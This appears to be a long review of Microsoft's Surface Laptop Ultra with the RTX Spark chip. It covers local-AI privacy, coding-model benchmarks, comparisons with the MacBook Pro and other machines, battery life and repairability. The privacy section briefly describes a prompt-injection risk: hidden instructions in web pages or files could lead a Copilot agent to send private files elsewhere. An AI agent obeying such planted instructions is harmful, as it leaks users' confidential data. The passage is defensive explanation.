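If a developer selects a local model, its input and output can stay on the laptop. This is an advantage for confidential code, medical records or legal documents. However, it applies only to the model, and other parts of an agent may still send data elsewhere.

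Automatic routing is the most obvious privacy gap. When a request goes to a cloud model, the relevant code or documents go too. VS Code labels each answer from the local model, but by the time the user sees that the label is missing, the data has already been sent. Anyone who wants privacy therefore has to select the local model directly and give up the automatic routing that Microsoft promotes.

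Even then, Copilot uses other models in the background. According to Visual Studio Code, the user's choice of chat model does not control tasks such as writing chat titles, summaries and descriptions of code changes. GitHub's models do these tasks by default when the user is signed in, which MAI-Code-1.1-Flash requires. A description of a code change can reveal a good deal about the code. Users can assign these tasks to a local model in the settings, but only if they know about the tasks. Copilot's semantic search and the suggestions that appear as a programmer types also depend on GitHub's service.

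Data can also leave the laptop through the agent's tools. GitHub's *Local sandboxing for GitHub Copilot now generally available* (2026) describes where the model runs and what its tools can reach as separate matters. In GitHub's sandbox, the agent's commands can access the internet by default, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. If a web page or downloaded file contains hidden instructions, the agent might follow them and send private files elsewhere, even though the model runs locally.

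VS Code warns that local models might lack the safety filters of GitHub's cloud models and be more susceptible to malicious instructions, especially if the user lets the agent act without asking. Someone who moves to a local model for privacy should also turn off the sandbox's internet access, or at least approve the agent's actions one by one.

The most private arrangement does not use Microsoft's model. VS Code can use a model in Ollama without an internet connection or a GitHub account, and the command-line version of Copilot has an offline mode that stops it from contacting GitHub's servers. Neither requires 128 GB of memory. A 32 GB Ultra running a smaller model could be more private than the top version running hybrid intelligence as Microsoft intends, though its answers would often be worse.

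As an alternative to local AI, GitHub lets some companies send Copilot's requests through their own cloud account, under data rules they have already agreed with the provider. This protects their data less than keeping everything on a laptop, but it lets them use much stronger models.

### Response time

A local model avoids the trip to a data center, which usually takes well under a second. At 55 tokens per second, the laptop takes about 11 seconds to generate the 600 tokens of a typical agent step, so a cloud model that generates tokens even slightly faster will finish first.

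Visual Studio Magazine's *Using Local AI to Cut Copilot Usage-Based Billing Shock* (2026) tried several models on a very small programming bug. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, fixed it locally in about 17 seconds, and Qwen3 8B, also running locally, needed about two minutes. GPT-4.1 took less than two seconds on GitHub's servers. The tests show that running a model locally doesn't make it fast, but they predate the Ultra, which would probably have been much faster than the computer in the article, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap on this laptop.

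Copilot took about 13 seconds for the same bug, only slightly less than the local Phi-4. An assistant does more than run a model, and the other work can take up most of the time in a short task. Phi-4 summarized five files in 16 seconds, compared with 20 for Copilot, but its summary was less accurate.

Local AI has a clearer advantage when the connection is slow or missing, as on a plane, or when a cloud service is overloaded. It may also be faster for Andreou's tax example, because a local model can search thousands of files for the relevant documents without uploading any. But MAI-Code-1.1-Flash can take a few minutes to load, so the user would need to keep it in memory to get quick answers.

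### How good the local model is

Microsoft's model card compares MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on several benchmarks with its predecessor and two small cloud models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model must fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects so that each project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench contains tasks for an agent to do through a command line. In the other benchmarks, the model builds a website from a description or a picture.

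| Test, share of tasks solved | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.9% | 51.7% | 49.4% | 60.7% |
| Web app from a description | 74.1% | – | 11.5% | 58.3% |
| Web app from a screenshot | 42.1% | – | 10.0% | 39.3% |
| Vision2Web, level 3 | 11.5% | – | 13.7% | 10.1% |

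Microsoft's model has the best score on every test except the last. It also uses fewer tokens, which matters more on a laptop than in a data center. On SWE-Bench Verified, it used an average of 8,600 tokens per task, compared with 20,900 for Haiku 4.5. At 55 tokens per second, generating 8,600 tokens takes about two and a half minutes, while 20,900 takes more than six.

These results deserve some caution. Microsoft tested all the models in the Copilot software it had used to train its own model, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. The two web app tests are internal to Microsoft, and Haiku 4.5 did so badly on them that the setup may not have suited it. The August card describes the cloud version. The PC version stores its parameters much less precisely and could score lower.

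The card does not compare Microsoft's model with a frontier model. Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about eight points more than Microsoft's model scored nine months later. That difference is approximate because the two companies ran the test differently. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models, up to Fable 5.2. The gap between the laptop and the best cloud models at the end of 2026 is therefore probably larger than eight points suggest, especially since SWE-Bench Verified leaves little room above 80% for newer models to show improvement.

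Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 36% of the time. The effect is usually weaker in practice because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it helps explain why developers pay 33 times as much per output token for Fable as for Microsoft's small model.

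The local model also faces cheaper competition at its own level. Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's small model in 2025, and GitHub now sells its successor, Haiku 5.5, for a tenth of the price. For inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 has half the input price of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and less than half the output price. Microsoft's comparison with Haiku 4.5 therefore gives a buyer in late 2026 little idea of what the same money buys in the cloud.

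MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is probably good enough for routine programming. Finding unused code, which Microsoft demonstrated, doesn't need a frontier model, and neither does making a small change that a test can check. Fable is more likely to be worth its price for a difficult bug that spans a large project, because a developer's time costs more than the tokens.

### Critics of the idea, and a reply

Freedman's review for Tom's Hardware praised the laptop's performance with AI models but listed among its drawbacks that "Windows doesn't take advantage of what RTX Spark offers". He found nothing new for ordinary Windows users who don't run AI models themselves. Owners can install Ollama or a programming tool that uses the GPU, but Windows itself offers little that needs such a powerful chip.

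Microsoft has little reason to change this soon. Very few Windows users could run a feature that needs 96 GB of GPU memory, so the company will probably keep designing for ordinary Copilot+ PCs and their much weaker NPUs. The planned hybrid features could use the Ultra's extra power, but they can also run in the cloud, so it is unclear how much better they will be on a $5,900 laptop than on a cheap one.

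Many Windows users also doubt that they want agents in the operating system. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) interviewed Davuluri about the backlash he received in November 2025 after he wrote that Windows was becoming an "agentic OS". He responded by committing to make Windows better and more reliable. Herrera recalls similar complaints about Copilot appearing everywhere in Windows. More local computing power does not address objections to the agents themselves, although these users may mind an assistant less if it keeps their files on the PC.

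Supporters reply that PCs need the computing power first, because developers won't write demanding local AI software for computers that can't run it. Hardawar's argument that RTX Spark is good for Windows in general rests partly on a similar hope that the software will follow. mniehaus had trouble with the setup, but he also expects some AI work to move from the cloud to people's own hardware.

Games that needed a separate GPU likewise became common only after enough people owned one. The history of the Copilot+ PC is less encouraging. More than two years after Microsoft introduced the label, Bowden wrote that the platform was only now progressing again after stagnating. But the Ultra starts from a better position than those laptops did because its GPU runs CUDA, so developers can use the chip today without waiting for Microsoft to build anything into Windows.

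## Speed against the MacBook Pro and other rivals

Like the Surface, Apple's MacBook Pro can run AI locally and has an Arm processor and a large pool of unified memory. Windows Central's *I tested RTX Spark, and here's what I learned* notes that AI developers had flocked to Apple's machines before RTX Spark existed. Microsoft claims on its product page that the Surface Laptop Ultra reaches up to 5.1 times the MacBook Pro's frame rate in the 3D program Unreal Engine 5 and generates AI video up to 5.4 times as fast.

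Both figures come from Principled Technologies, a testing company that Microsoft hired. It compared several pre-release RTX Spark computers, including the Ultra, to a 16-inch MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Pro chip. All the computers had 64 GB of memory. Most of the frame-rate lead comes from a setting that only the Windows computers used. The video result is better evidence, but it covers a narrower task.

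### The frame rate in Unreal Engine 5

Game studios and filmmakers use Unreal Engine to build 3D scenes and move through them while they work. Principled Technologies tested with City Sample, a free demo of a large city from the engine's developer. It ran the demo at 2560 × 1440 pixels with ray tracing, which calculates how light travels through the scene.

With frame generation, the GPU calculates only some of the frames from the 3D scene. An AI model compares two of these, estimates how each part of the picture moved and produces extra frames to show between them. At the 4X setting, the model produces three of every four frames on the screen.

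The Windows computers ran at a constant 4X, so their GPUs rendered only one in four of the frames counted, while the MacBook's figure counts only rendered frames. If the MacBook rendered 20 frames per second, a computer with 5.1 times that rate would show 102, but its GPU would have rendered only 25.5 of them. In rendered frames, the lead falls from 5.1 times to about 1.3 times.

Even the 1.3 figure includes help from AI, because the Windows computers also used DLSS Super Resolution, Nvidia's upscaling software. The GPU renders a smaller picture, and the software enlarges it. For a 2560 × 1440 picture, the GPU renders 44% of the pixels in "Quality" mode and only 25% in "Performance" mode. Microsoft's footnote does not give the mode or mention any upscaling on the Mac.

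A rough estimate of the lead without upscaling or frame generation needs two assumptions. If upscaling made rendering 1.5 times as fast, removing it would reduce the lead from 1.3 times the Mac's speed to 0.85 times. But frame generation also takes GPU time. If turning it off let the GPU render 15% more frames, the ratio would rise to 0.98. The two laptops would then be about equally fast, although other plausible assumptions could put either one ahead by a few tens of percent.

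Frame generation is still useful to someone moving a camera through a scene because the motion looks smoother, but it does not make the program respond faster. At 25.5 rendered frames per second, a new frame is rendered only every 39 milliseconds, and the software has to hold it back while it shows the generated ones. The Ultra's screen also refreshes at most 120 times per second, so with 4X frame generation it cannot show any benefit from rendering more than 30 frames per second.

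Apple has its own upscaling and frame generation technology, MetalFX, which programs have to support individually. A test would have been fair with both companies' techniques turned on or both turned off. Microsoft discloses the settings, but only in footnote 34.

In June, Nvidia's partners showed *Pragmata* and *Alan Wake 2* running on RTX Spark laptops with 2X frame generation, according to Wccftech's *RTX Spark laptops shown to run PRAGMATA and Alan Wake 2 fluidly*. At that setting, half of the frames are generated. Nvidia's current GPUs can go up to 6X, so a reported frame rate means little without the frame generation setting.

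### AI video generation

For the second claim, Principled Technologies ran LTX-2.3, a video model with 22 billion parameters, in ComfyUI, a free program for running image and video models. The model made 1280 × 720 pixel clips from a written description. Each clip had 121 frames, or about five seconds at the usual 24 frames per second.

A video model of this kind starts with random noise and removes it in a series of passes until a picture appears. Each pass processes all the frames of the clip together. Computing power limits the speed far more than memory bandwidth does, as is also the case when a language model processes a prompt. This kind of work suits the N1X's tensor cores best, so a large lead over the M5 Pro is plausible.

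Part of the lead may come from software. ComfyUI relies on PyTorch, whose developers have put much more work into CUDA than into Apple's GPUs. ComfyUI users benefit from this today, but a software update could shrink the advantage.

The number format could matter even more. At 16 bits per parameter, the model alone takes up 44 GB, which leaves little room on a 64 GB computer, so the testers may have used a smaller version. If the PCs calculated in 8 bits and the Mac in 16, that alone could account for a twofold difference in speed. Microsoft's footnote gives neither the format nor the time it took to generate each clip.

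The result is also a poor guide to how fast the laptops run chatbots and coding agents. The speed of writing text depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the M5 Pro's 307 GB/s is nearly the same as the N1X's maximum of 300 GB/s. The two laptops in this test should therefore write text at about the same speed, despite the fivefold difference in video. The Ultra should have an advantage only in reading long prompts.

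### Why the choice of Mac matters

Apple also sells the MacBook Pro with the M5 Max, which has up to 40 GPU cores, twice as many as the M5 Pro, and up to twice the memory bandwidth. If doubling the cores doubled the speed, the Ultra's lead in video generation would fall from 5.4 times to 2.7 times. In Unreal Engine, the Ultra would render about 64% as many frames as the Mac, even with the benefit of upscaling. Programs rarely run twice as fast on twice the cores, so the Ultra would probably do slightly better than these estimates.

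Microsoft's advertising compares the Ultra with an M5 Pro MacBook Pro. That is a defensible choice for the 64 GB Ultra, since both machines had the same amount of memory. The results are harder to apply to the most expensive Ultra, which has 128 GB. The M5 Pro supports at most 64 GB, so anyone who wants 128 GB in a MacBook Pro has to buy an M5 Max.

The "up to" figure may also come from a PC other than the Surface, since Principled Technologies tested a selection of RTX Spark machines. Wccftech reports that the Surface has a power limit of 110 watts and that some Asus laptops have a limit of 140, which gives them slightly higher frame rates. Both limits are above Nvidia's range for the chip in laptops, so they may include power for other parts of the computer. But if the Asus laptops do have the higher limit, the Ultra is not the fastest RTX Spark laptop.

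### Independent results

The first independent results for finished RTX Spark laptops appeared on October 15, the day before the Ultra shipped, in articles including HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark*. TweakPC's *Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* (2026) summarized the first German tests the same day. Hellard's *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI* (2026) later reviewed the Ultra for IT Pro from an office worker's point of view.

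| Source | Tested | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr | Ultra, 20-core chip, 128 GB | MacBook Pro with M5 Max | The Mac has the faster CPU and GPU |
| Tom's Guide | RTX Spark | Apple chips | Apple wins on CPU speed, but Nvidia's GPU is exceptionally fast |
| HotHardware | N1X laptop | Other laptop chips | Leading GPU and AI speed, good multi-core speed, low single-core scores |
| Hellard | Ultra | – | Strong multi-core speed, weak single-core speed |
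| Tom's Hardware | Ultra, 20-core chip | – | Impressive in local AI, less so in games |
| TweakPC | RTX Spark PCs | Intel and AMD PCs with a separate GPU | The CPU lags, and the older type of PC is better value for games and ordinary programs |

#### The CPU

Reviewers agree most clearly about the CPU, which is fast with all 20 cores busy but less impressive on a single core. The multi-core speed helps with jobs that divide into many parts, such as compiling a large program or exporting a video. Single-core speed affects work that has to happen in sequence, including much of what a browser or an office program does, and a buyer is likely to notice it more often.

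The age of the design probably explains some of this. Arm announced the Cortex-X925, the N1X's fast core, in May 2024, more than a year before Apple introduced the M5 generation. Emulation further slows programs that run through Prism.

The chip looked better in results from August. Tom's Hardware's *Two variants of Nvidia's RTX Spark show up on Geekbench* reported that the 20-core version beat most Intel and AMD laptop chips in both single-core and multi-core tests. Dexter (2026), in *20-ядерная платформа Nvidia RTX Spark N1X обошла топовые 16-ядерные AMD Ryzen AI*, listed AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra X9 388H among the chips it beat. Geekbench is a general speed test that anyone can run, and these entries appeared two months before the launch.

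The two sets of results are compatible, because Geekbench has a native Arm version that avoids emulation, and because a chip can beat most Intel and AMD processors while trailing Apple's by a wide margin. The October tests are more useful for choosing between the Ultra and a Mac. The CPU may still be a clear improvement for someone with an older Windows laptop, at least in native programs.

Hellard doubted that people outside AI development and similar work would strain the Ultra much. Email and documents don't need its multi-core speed, and its weak single-core performance is unlikely to matter much for them.

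#### The GPU

Tom's Guide and Barr seem to disagree about the GPU. England, who tested it for Tom's Guide, wrote that it "just broke my testing charts", while Barr found the M5 Max faster in raw GPU performance. This may be because "GPU speed" covers several kinds of work. Tests that use ray tracing, CUDA or the tensor cores favor Nvidia, while tests of ordinary graphics calculation give it less of an advantage. Programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth favor the M5 Max.

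Barr tested the most expensive Ultra, with the full chip and 128 GB of memory, so a buyer cannot close the gap to the M5 Max by choosing a better configuration. The cheaper Ultras with the reduced chip should be further behind.

Reviews published after Apple updated the MacBook Pro in the fall reached a similar ranking. On November 13, Hardawar (2026), in *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, called the laptop the most powerful Surface yet but wrote that "it still lags behind Apple", although he had earlier argued that RTX Spark was good for Windows. Eight days later, Hanson (2026), in TechRadar's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review*, praised its graphics and local AI performance but concluded that it could not compete with the latest MacBook Pro. His reasons included the Surface's speed, price, screen and battery life.

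#### Games

The N1X has as many GPU cores as a desktop RTX 5070 but is unlikely to match its gaming performance. The desktop card can use up to 250 watts by itself, while the N1X has to run both a CPU and a GPU on at most 80 watts. The card also has more than twice the memory bandwidth and doesn't share it with a CPU. Notebookinfo's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X 6144-Core GPU Grafikkarte* lists a top clock speed of 2.35 GHz for the N1X's GPU, about 7% below the GB10's. At that speed, the GPU can perform about 29 trillion 32-bit operations per second, but it can only hold that speed while the chip has enough power.

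Most games also run through emulation, and some online games don't run at all. Tom's Hardware was less impressed by the Ultra's gaming than by its AI performance, and TweakPC recommends a conventional PC for games. The Ultra can be good for games if someone bought it for other work, but it makes little sense as a gaming laptop because much of its price goes toward memory that games don't use.

#### The July prototype

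The earliest detailed test was of a prototype. In July, TechSpot reported that a forum user called Fouquin claimed to have found it by a road near Microsoft's headquarters. The prototype scored lower than the M5 Pro in Blender, a 3D program, and in the rendering test Cinebench. Fouquin used drivers from November 2025 and then an early preview version. The laptop also paired the full chip with 24 GB of memory, a combination Microsoft does not sell. Tests of the finished laptop have replaced these results.

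### Other machines for local AI

For local AI, memory size and bandwidth matter at least as much as benchmark scores. The table lists the maximum memory for each type of machine. The prices for the AMD desktop and the DGX Spark date from 2025, before the worst of the memory shortage, so they are probably too low for late 2026.

| Machine | Maximum memory | Bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra | 128 GB | up to 300 GB/s | $2,599.99 with 24 GB, $5,899.99 with 128 GB |
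| Other RTX Spark laptops | 128 GB | 273–300 GB/s | from €3,299 in Germany, full chip |
| MacBook Pro with M5 Pro | 64 GB | 307 GB/s | from $2,899 with the new 14-inch screen |
| MacBook Pro with M5 Max | 128 GB | 460 or 614 GB/s | – |
| PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | $1,999 for a 128 GB desktop in 2025 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $3,999 at launch in 2025 |
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | up to 300 GB/s | – |

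#### MacBook Pro

Apple updated its laptops three weeks after Microsoft announced the Ultra's price. The main change was an OLED touchscreen, which Apple calls PROLED XDR. According to Apple's *MacBook Pro with PROLED XDR Display*, these laptops went on sale on November 6 with the M5 Pro or M5 Max. Mehrotra (2026) points out in *The MacBook Pro finally gets a touchscreen with M5 Pro muscle* that they have no new chip, so Microsoft's comparisons with the M5 Pro remained current.

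The cheapest Ultra costs about $300 less than the 14-inch PROLED MacBook Pro, but it has half the storage. With 1 TB in both, the Mac is about $300 cheaper, based on the $3,199.99 Amazon price that Freedman's review lists for the Ultra. Hanson considers the Mac better value, partly for its storage and partly because he prefers its screen. The Ultra's screen is slightly larger, and its price had already dropped a little by late November, when Amazon sold the basic version for $2,537.

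The M5 Max MacBook Pro is probably the best laptop for people who mainly want to run large language models and don't need CUDA. Its memory bandwidth of 614 GB/s gives it twice the Ultra's maximum speed for generating text, which matters most for dense models. The M5 Pro suits programmers and video editors who want a fast CPU and can manage with models that fit in 64 GB.

Apple also sells a cheaper MacBook Pro with the newer M6 chip. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Updates the Entry-Level 14-Inch MacBook Pro with the M6*, reports that it starts at $1,999 and has two more CPU cores and two more GPU cores than the M5 version. The M6 belongs to Apple's basic line of chips. The M5 it replaced supported at most 32 GB of memory at 153 GB/s, so this line suits ordinary programming and small models. More powerful M6 versions will presumably follow, and a patient buyer could wait for them.

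#### AMD Ryzen AI Max

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, also known as Strix Halo, is the closest alternative among traditional PC chips. It has unified memory like the N1X, but its CPU uses the x86 instruction set, so it runs older Windows programs, drivers and anti-cheat software without emulation. Manufacturers sell it in laptops and small desktops.

The AMD chip's memory bandwidth is 15% below the N1X's maximum, so it should generate text only a little more slowly. Its GPU has a theoretical speed of about 59 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for the N1X, so it takes longer to process long prompts and generate video. It also can't run CUDA programs directly. The two chips probably have similar amounts of memory available for models. AMD's chip can give its GPU up to 96 GB in Windows, and TweakPC puts RTX Spark's maximum at 96 GB, presumably the share of 128 GB that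 the GPU can use.

This makes AMD a good choice for people who want to chat with a large mixture-of-experts model at home, especially if they also depend on old Windows software. Researchers and developers whose tools need CUDA would pay less upfront for an AMD machine but lose time getting their software to work.

#### Other RTX Spark laptops

Dell, HP, Lenovo, Asus and MSI also sell RTX Spark computers. Since they use the same chip and run the same software, the choice depends mainly on design, cooling and price. Asus's ProArt laptops, for example, are 12.9 mm thick and have OLED screens, according to The Shortcut's *Nvidia RTX Spark laptops*. MSI's Prestige N16 Flip has a screen that folds over.

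Other laptops with the full chip may also be cheaper. Notebookinfo found ten in Germany, starting at €3,299, or €2,772 without sales tax. Microsoft's cheapest US model with the full chip costs $3,699.99 before tax, so the cheapest laptop in Germany costs less if a euro is worth less than $1.33. The comparison is rough, because that laptop may have less memory or storage.

Buyers should check the memory speed before choosing a laptop with this chip. Notebookinfo lists 273 GB/s for the full chip, but Wiggers's data for the Ultra suggest 300. The site may have copied the number from the GB10, or some manufacturers may use slower memory. Text generation would be up to 9% slower at 273 GB/s than at 300.

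#### Desktops

People who do most of their AI work in one place can buy a desktop and avoid paying for a laptop's screen and battery. A desktop can also give the chip up to 140 watts, which should help with long prompts and video generation.

The DGX Spark suits developers who work in Linux, particularly those who want to connect two machines to run a model that doesn't fit in 128 GB. Timm (2026), in *RTX Spark im Test*, notes that Nvidia has added a 64 GB version. That version can't hold gpt-oss-120b, a model of the size that justifies the DGX Spark for many owners, so it mainly suits people who develop with smaller models.

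The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box is the natural choice for a developer who wants Windows and needs agents to run for hours, but other manufacturers make competing machines. Timm tested a small MSI desktop with 128 GB in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ mit Nvidia RTX Spark im Test* when such machines went on sale on November 18. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* called one of these desktops brilliant but said most people could do without the "AI tax".

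A desktop can also run a large model for a cheap laptop over the network. A 128 GB DGX Spark at its launch price and Microsoft's $949.99 Surface Laptop would together cost about $4,950, or about $950 less than the top Ultra. The owner would need an internet connection to use the model away from home, but could leave a job running with the laptop closed.

The 128 GB Ultra mainly suits people who need CUDA, Windows and a large AI model on one portable computer. Examples include a developer who tests AI software at customers' offices and a video artist who generates clips while traveling. Versions with less memory suit people who want Nvidia's GPU for 3D or video work and expect to run only smaller language models.

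## Battery life, noise and what reviewers concluded

The Surface Laptop Ultra runs almost as fast on battery as it does plugged in, but a demanding AI job would probably empty the battery in one to two hours. Ordinary work drains it much more slowly. Reviewers disagreed about whether the battery lasts long enough, mainly because they compared the laptop with different competitors. Most liked the design, the screen and the speed of local AI, and most found the laptop expensive and heavy.

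### Cooling, weight and noise

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. At 80 watts, Nvidia's maximum for the N1X in laptops, the fans have to push about 3.3 liters of air through the case every second if the air warms by 20 °C on the way.

The Ultra has two fans, which Microsoft told The Shortcut are the biggest it has ever put in a Surface. Larger fans can move the same amount of air at a lower speed, which makes less noise, but the laptop is still loud when it works hard. The Shortcut compared the sound in June to a portable fan on full power, and Freedman still listed "lots of fan noise" among the drawbacks of the finished machine. Tom's Guide's *I broke up with my MacBook Pro for Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* adds that the laptop "can get hot fast".

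Chatting with a local language model should be much quieter than generating video, which keeps the GPU fully busy. When Wiggers ran language models on the Ultra, the GPU averaged only 33 watts, so the whole chip probably produced about half its maximum heat. Less heat lets the fans run slower, and halving a fan's speed typically makes it about 15 decibels quieter, which most people hear as less than half as loud.

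At 4.5 pounds, the Ultra is nearly a pound heavier than several versions of the 14-inch MacBook Pro and slightly lighter than the 16-inch one, according to Barr. At 18 mm, it is thicker than both. Barr also found it not much more portable than gaming laptops. It is thinner than Lenovo's Legion 5i but slightly heavier. The Razer Blade 16 is thinner than the Ultra and weighs only a little more.

Freedman attributes the weight to the cooling needed for a chip that runs AI models. That is probably only part of the explanation, since Asus sells 12.9 mm thick laptops with the same chip. The Ultra's sturdy aluminum body, large battery and full-size ports also add weight or take up space.

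### Battery life in ordinary use

Microsoft claims up to 15 hours of video or 12 hours of web browsing. It measured both in September 2026 on preproduction laptops with the full chip, 64 GB of memory and 1 TB of storage. In the video test, the laptop played a 1080p file from its own drive until the battery was empty. In the browsing test, it loaded twelve popular websites in several tabs. Microsoft set the screen to 150 nits, turned off automatic brightness and left all other settings at their defaults.

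The battery holds 92 watt-hours (Wh), enough to supply 92 watts for one hour. Microsoft's results therefore mean the whole laptop averaged 6.1 watts for video and 7.7 for browsing. Those figures are low for such a powerful machine because most of the chip can idle during light work, and because 150 nits is a modest brightness for a screen that can exceed 1,000.

Because the laptop uses so little power, one extra watt would cut its browsing time from 12 hours to 10.6, and five extra watts would cut it to 7.2. A brighter screen, a video call or a program running through the Prism emulator could easily add that much.

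WhatPSU's *In-Depth Look at the Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra*, which seems to describe the prototype that a forum user tested before the launch, puts its idle power at 7 to 8 watts in the most economical mode. Microsoft's later test machines had to play video on less power than that to reach 15 hours. Better drivers may well have made this possible.

Reviewers of the finished laptop were mostly less enthusiastic than Microsoft:

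- Barr found that the battery could handle a work day.
- Freedman wrote that battery life "could be better".
- Tom's Guide found that it trailed Apple's.
- Hellard called it "mediocre".
- Hanson called it "drastically shorter than the MacBook Pro's".

These judgments don't necessarily conflict. The Ultra would last eight hours at an average of 11.5 watts, which is 50% more power than it used in Microsoft's browsing test. Eight hours would be enough for Barr's work day but would disappoint someone whose MacBook lasts much longer.

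The reviewers also had different buyers in mind. Barr compared the Ultra with other powerful laptops, many of which run down quickly, and was pleased that RTX Spark machines don't sacrifice battery life for speed. Hanson judged it as a rival to the MacBook Pro. Hellard considered office workers, who have little use for the GPU and so get little in return for a shorter battery life.

Battery size can't explain much of Apple's lead. Airlines generally require special approval for batteries above 100 Wh, so laptop makers rarely exceed that limit, and a 100 Wh battery would hold only 9% more than the Ultra's. If a MacBook Pro lasts far longer, it must be mainly because it uses less power. The 100 Wh limit also means Microsoft couldn't fix this with a much bigger battery.

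### Speed on battery

Microsoft also claims that the Ultra hardly slows down when unplugged. In August 2026, the company ran 20 standard benchmarks on a prerelease laptop, both plugged in and on battery. The battery scores ranged from 95.6% to 101.0% of the plugged-in scores and averaged 99.6%. The scores above 100% are presumably normal variation between runs.

Many fast Windows laptops slow down considerably on battery because their CPU and GPU together can use 200 watts or more, which is more than the battery can supply. The N1X needs far less power, so Microsoft's result is plausible.

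Independent testing supports it, though in less detail. Barr lists strong unplugged performance among the Ultra's advantages. WhatPSU reports that the prototype's GPU was as fast on battery as when plugged in.

However, Microsoft tested speed in the "Best Performance" power mode and tested video and browsing battery life with the default settings, so buyers should not expect 12 hours of browsing in "Best Performance" mode. The prototype used 23 watts in its performance mode even when idle, which would empty the battery in four hours. The finished laptop may do better, but it makes sense to turn on this mode only for demanding jobs.

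### Running AI on battery

Running time is the battery's capacity divided by the power a task uses. The first two rows below come from Microsoft's tests and the third from the prototype. The last two are estimates. The estimate for text generation adds 17 watts for the rest of the laptop to the 33 watts Wiggers measured for the GPU. The estimate for a fully loaded chip adds 10 watts for the screen and other parts to Nvidia's maximum of 80 watts.

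| Task | Average power | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a video | 6.1 W | 15 hours |
| Browsing the web | 7.7 W | 12 hours |
| Idle in performance mode (prototype) | 23 W | 4 hours |
| Writing text with a language model | about 50 W | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Generating video, or reading long prompts | about 90 W | about 1 hour |

If the laptop can draw 110 watts, the limit Wccftech gives for the Surface, the last figure falls to 50 minutes. Real times would also be a little shorter than the calculated ones, because Windows shuts the laptop down before the battery is empty.

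Occasional chatbot use has little effect on battery life. At 55 tokens per second, a 400-token answer uses roughly 0.1% of the battery, or about 1% if the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning.

An agent uses much more of the battery because it can work without a break. The 20-step programming task described earlier takes about 12 minutes if the software keeps its KV cache between steps, and one charge would cover about nine such tasks. If the software has to reread the whole history at every step, the task takes 57 minutes, most of it spent on prompt processing, and could use nearly the whole battery.

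This limits one of the main attractions of local AI, that it works without an internet connection. On a long flight, the Ultra could answer questions for hours, but an agent running nonstop would drain the battery in less than two hours. Eight hours of continuous text generation would use about 400 Wh, more than four full charges.

#### The charger

The Ultra comes with a 140-watt USB-C charger, although in some countries Microsoft includes it only with certain configurations. If the laptop uses 90 watts at full load, the remaining 50 watts can fill the battery in about two hours. A 65-watt charger, a common size for thin laptops, would be enough for office work, but during a demanding AI job the battery would have to supply the extra power or the chip would have to slow down.

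Fast charging requires at least 115 watts. According to its fine print, Microsoft based its fast-charging information on a test from December 2024. That was nearly two years before the Ultra went on sale, so Microsoft probably tested another Surface.

### Screen, ports and touchpad

The screen is one of the Ultra's most popular features. Its mini-LED backlight is made up of many small lamps that can brighten or dim separately, so the laptop can make a small highlight, such as a reflection of the sun, very bright while keeping other parts of the picture dark. Microsoft's figure of 2,000 nits applies only to such highlights. The company measured this peak over 10% of the screen with HDR content, meaning video or images with a wider range of brightness. Ordinary content is less bright, though Brecher, in *Surface Laptop Ultra verdoppelt Reparatur-Wertung des Apple MacBook Pro im iFixit-Teardown*,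 still describes the screen as exceeding 1,000 nits.

Freedman called the screen "gorgeous" and exceptionally bright. Tom's Guide praised its smooth motion and accurate colors but found it less vivid than OLED, whose pixels each produce their own light and can turn off completely. Hanson thought it was very good but preferred the new MacBook Pro's OLED screen. The Ultra's brightness may matter more to people who often work near a window, but those who watch films in a dark room will probably prefer OLED.

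The touchscreen doesn't support Microsoft's Surface pens, which is surprising for a laptop for creative professionals. Illustrators who draw on the screen will need a different computer or a drawing tablet.

Reviewers also liked the magnetic USB-C port. Tom's Guide called it "durable and brilliant", and Freedman found it both fun and useful. A magnetic plug comes loose when someone trips over the cable, so the laptop is less likely to fall. The Ultra has three USB-C ports in total, all of which support USB4, a fast standard for external drives and monitors.

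The haptic touchpad vibrates to imitate a click, and it can also vibrate slightly in response to certain actions in Windows and in programs that support this. Barr and Tom's Guide both praised it. Barr also liked the speakers and the quick face recognition, but thought the webcam was nothing special. Tom's Guide liked the keyboard, while Hellard found its keys a little small.

### Repairs

The Ultra is much easier to repair than a MacBook Pro. The repair company iFixit took one apart and gave it 8 out of 10 for repairability, compared with 4 for the M5 MacBook Pro (何, 2026, *Surface Laptop Ultra維修性獲iFixit高評8分 達MacBook Pro兩倍*). iFixit has a business interest in repairable Surfaces because its store is due to sell Microsoft's spare parts, but the teardown details support a high score.

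To open the laptop, the owner removes four clip-on feet and the screws under them. One screw holds the storage drive. Screws rather than glue hold the battery, and a QR code on it links to the repair manual. Brecher reports that the speakers, the headphone jack and the magnetic USB-C port are similarly easy to replace.

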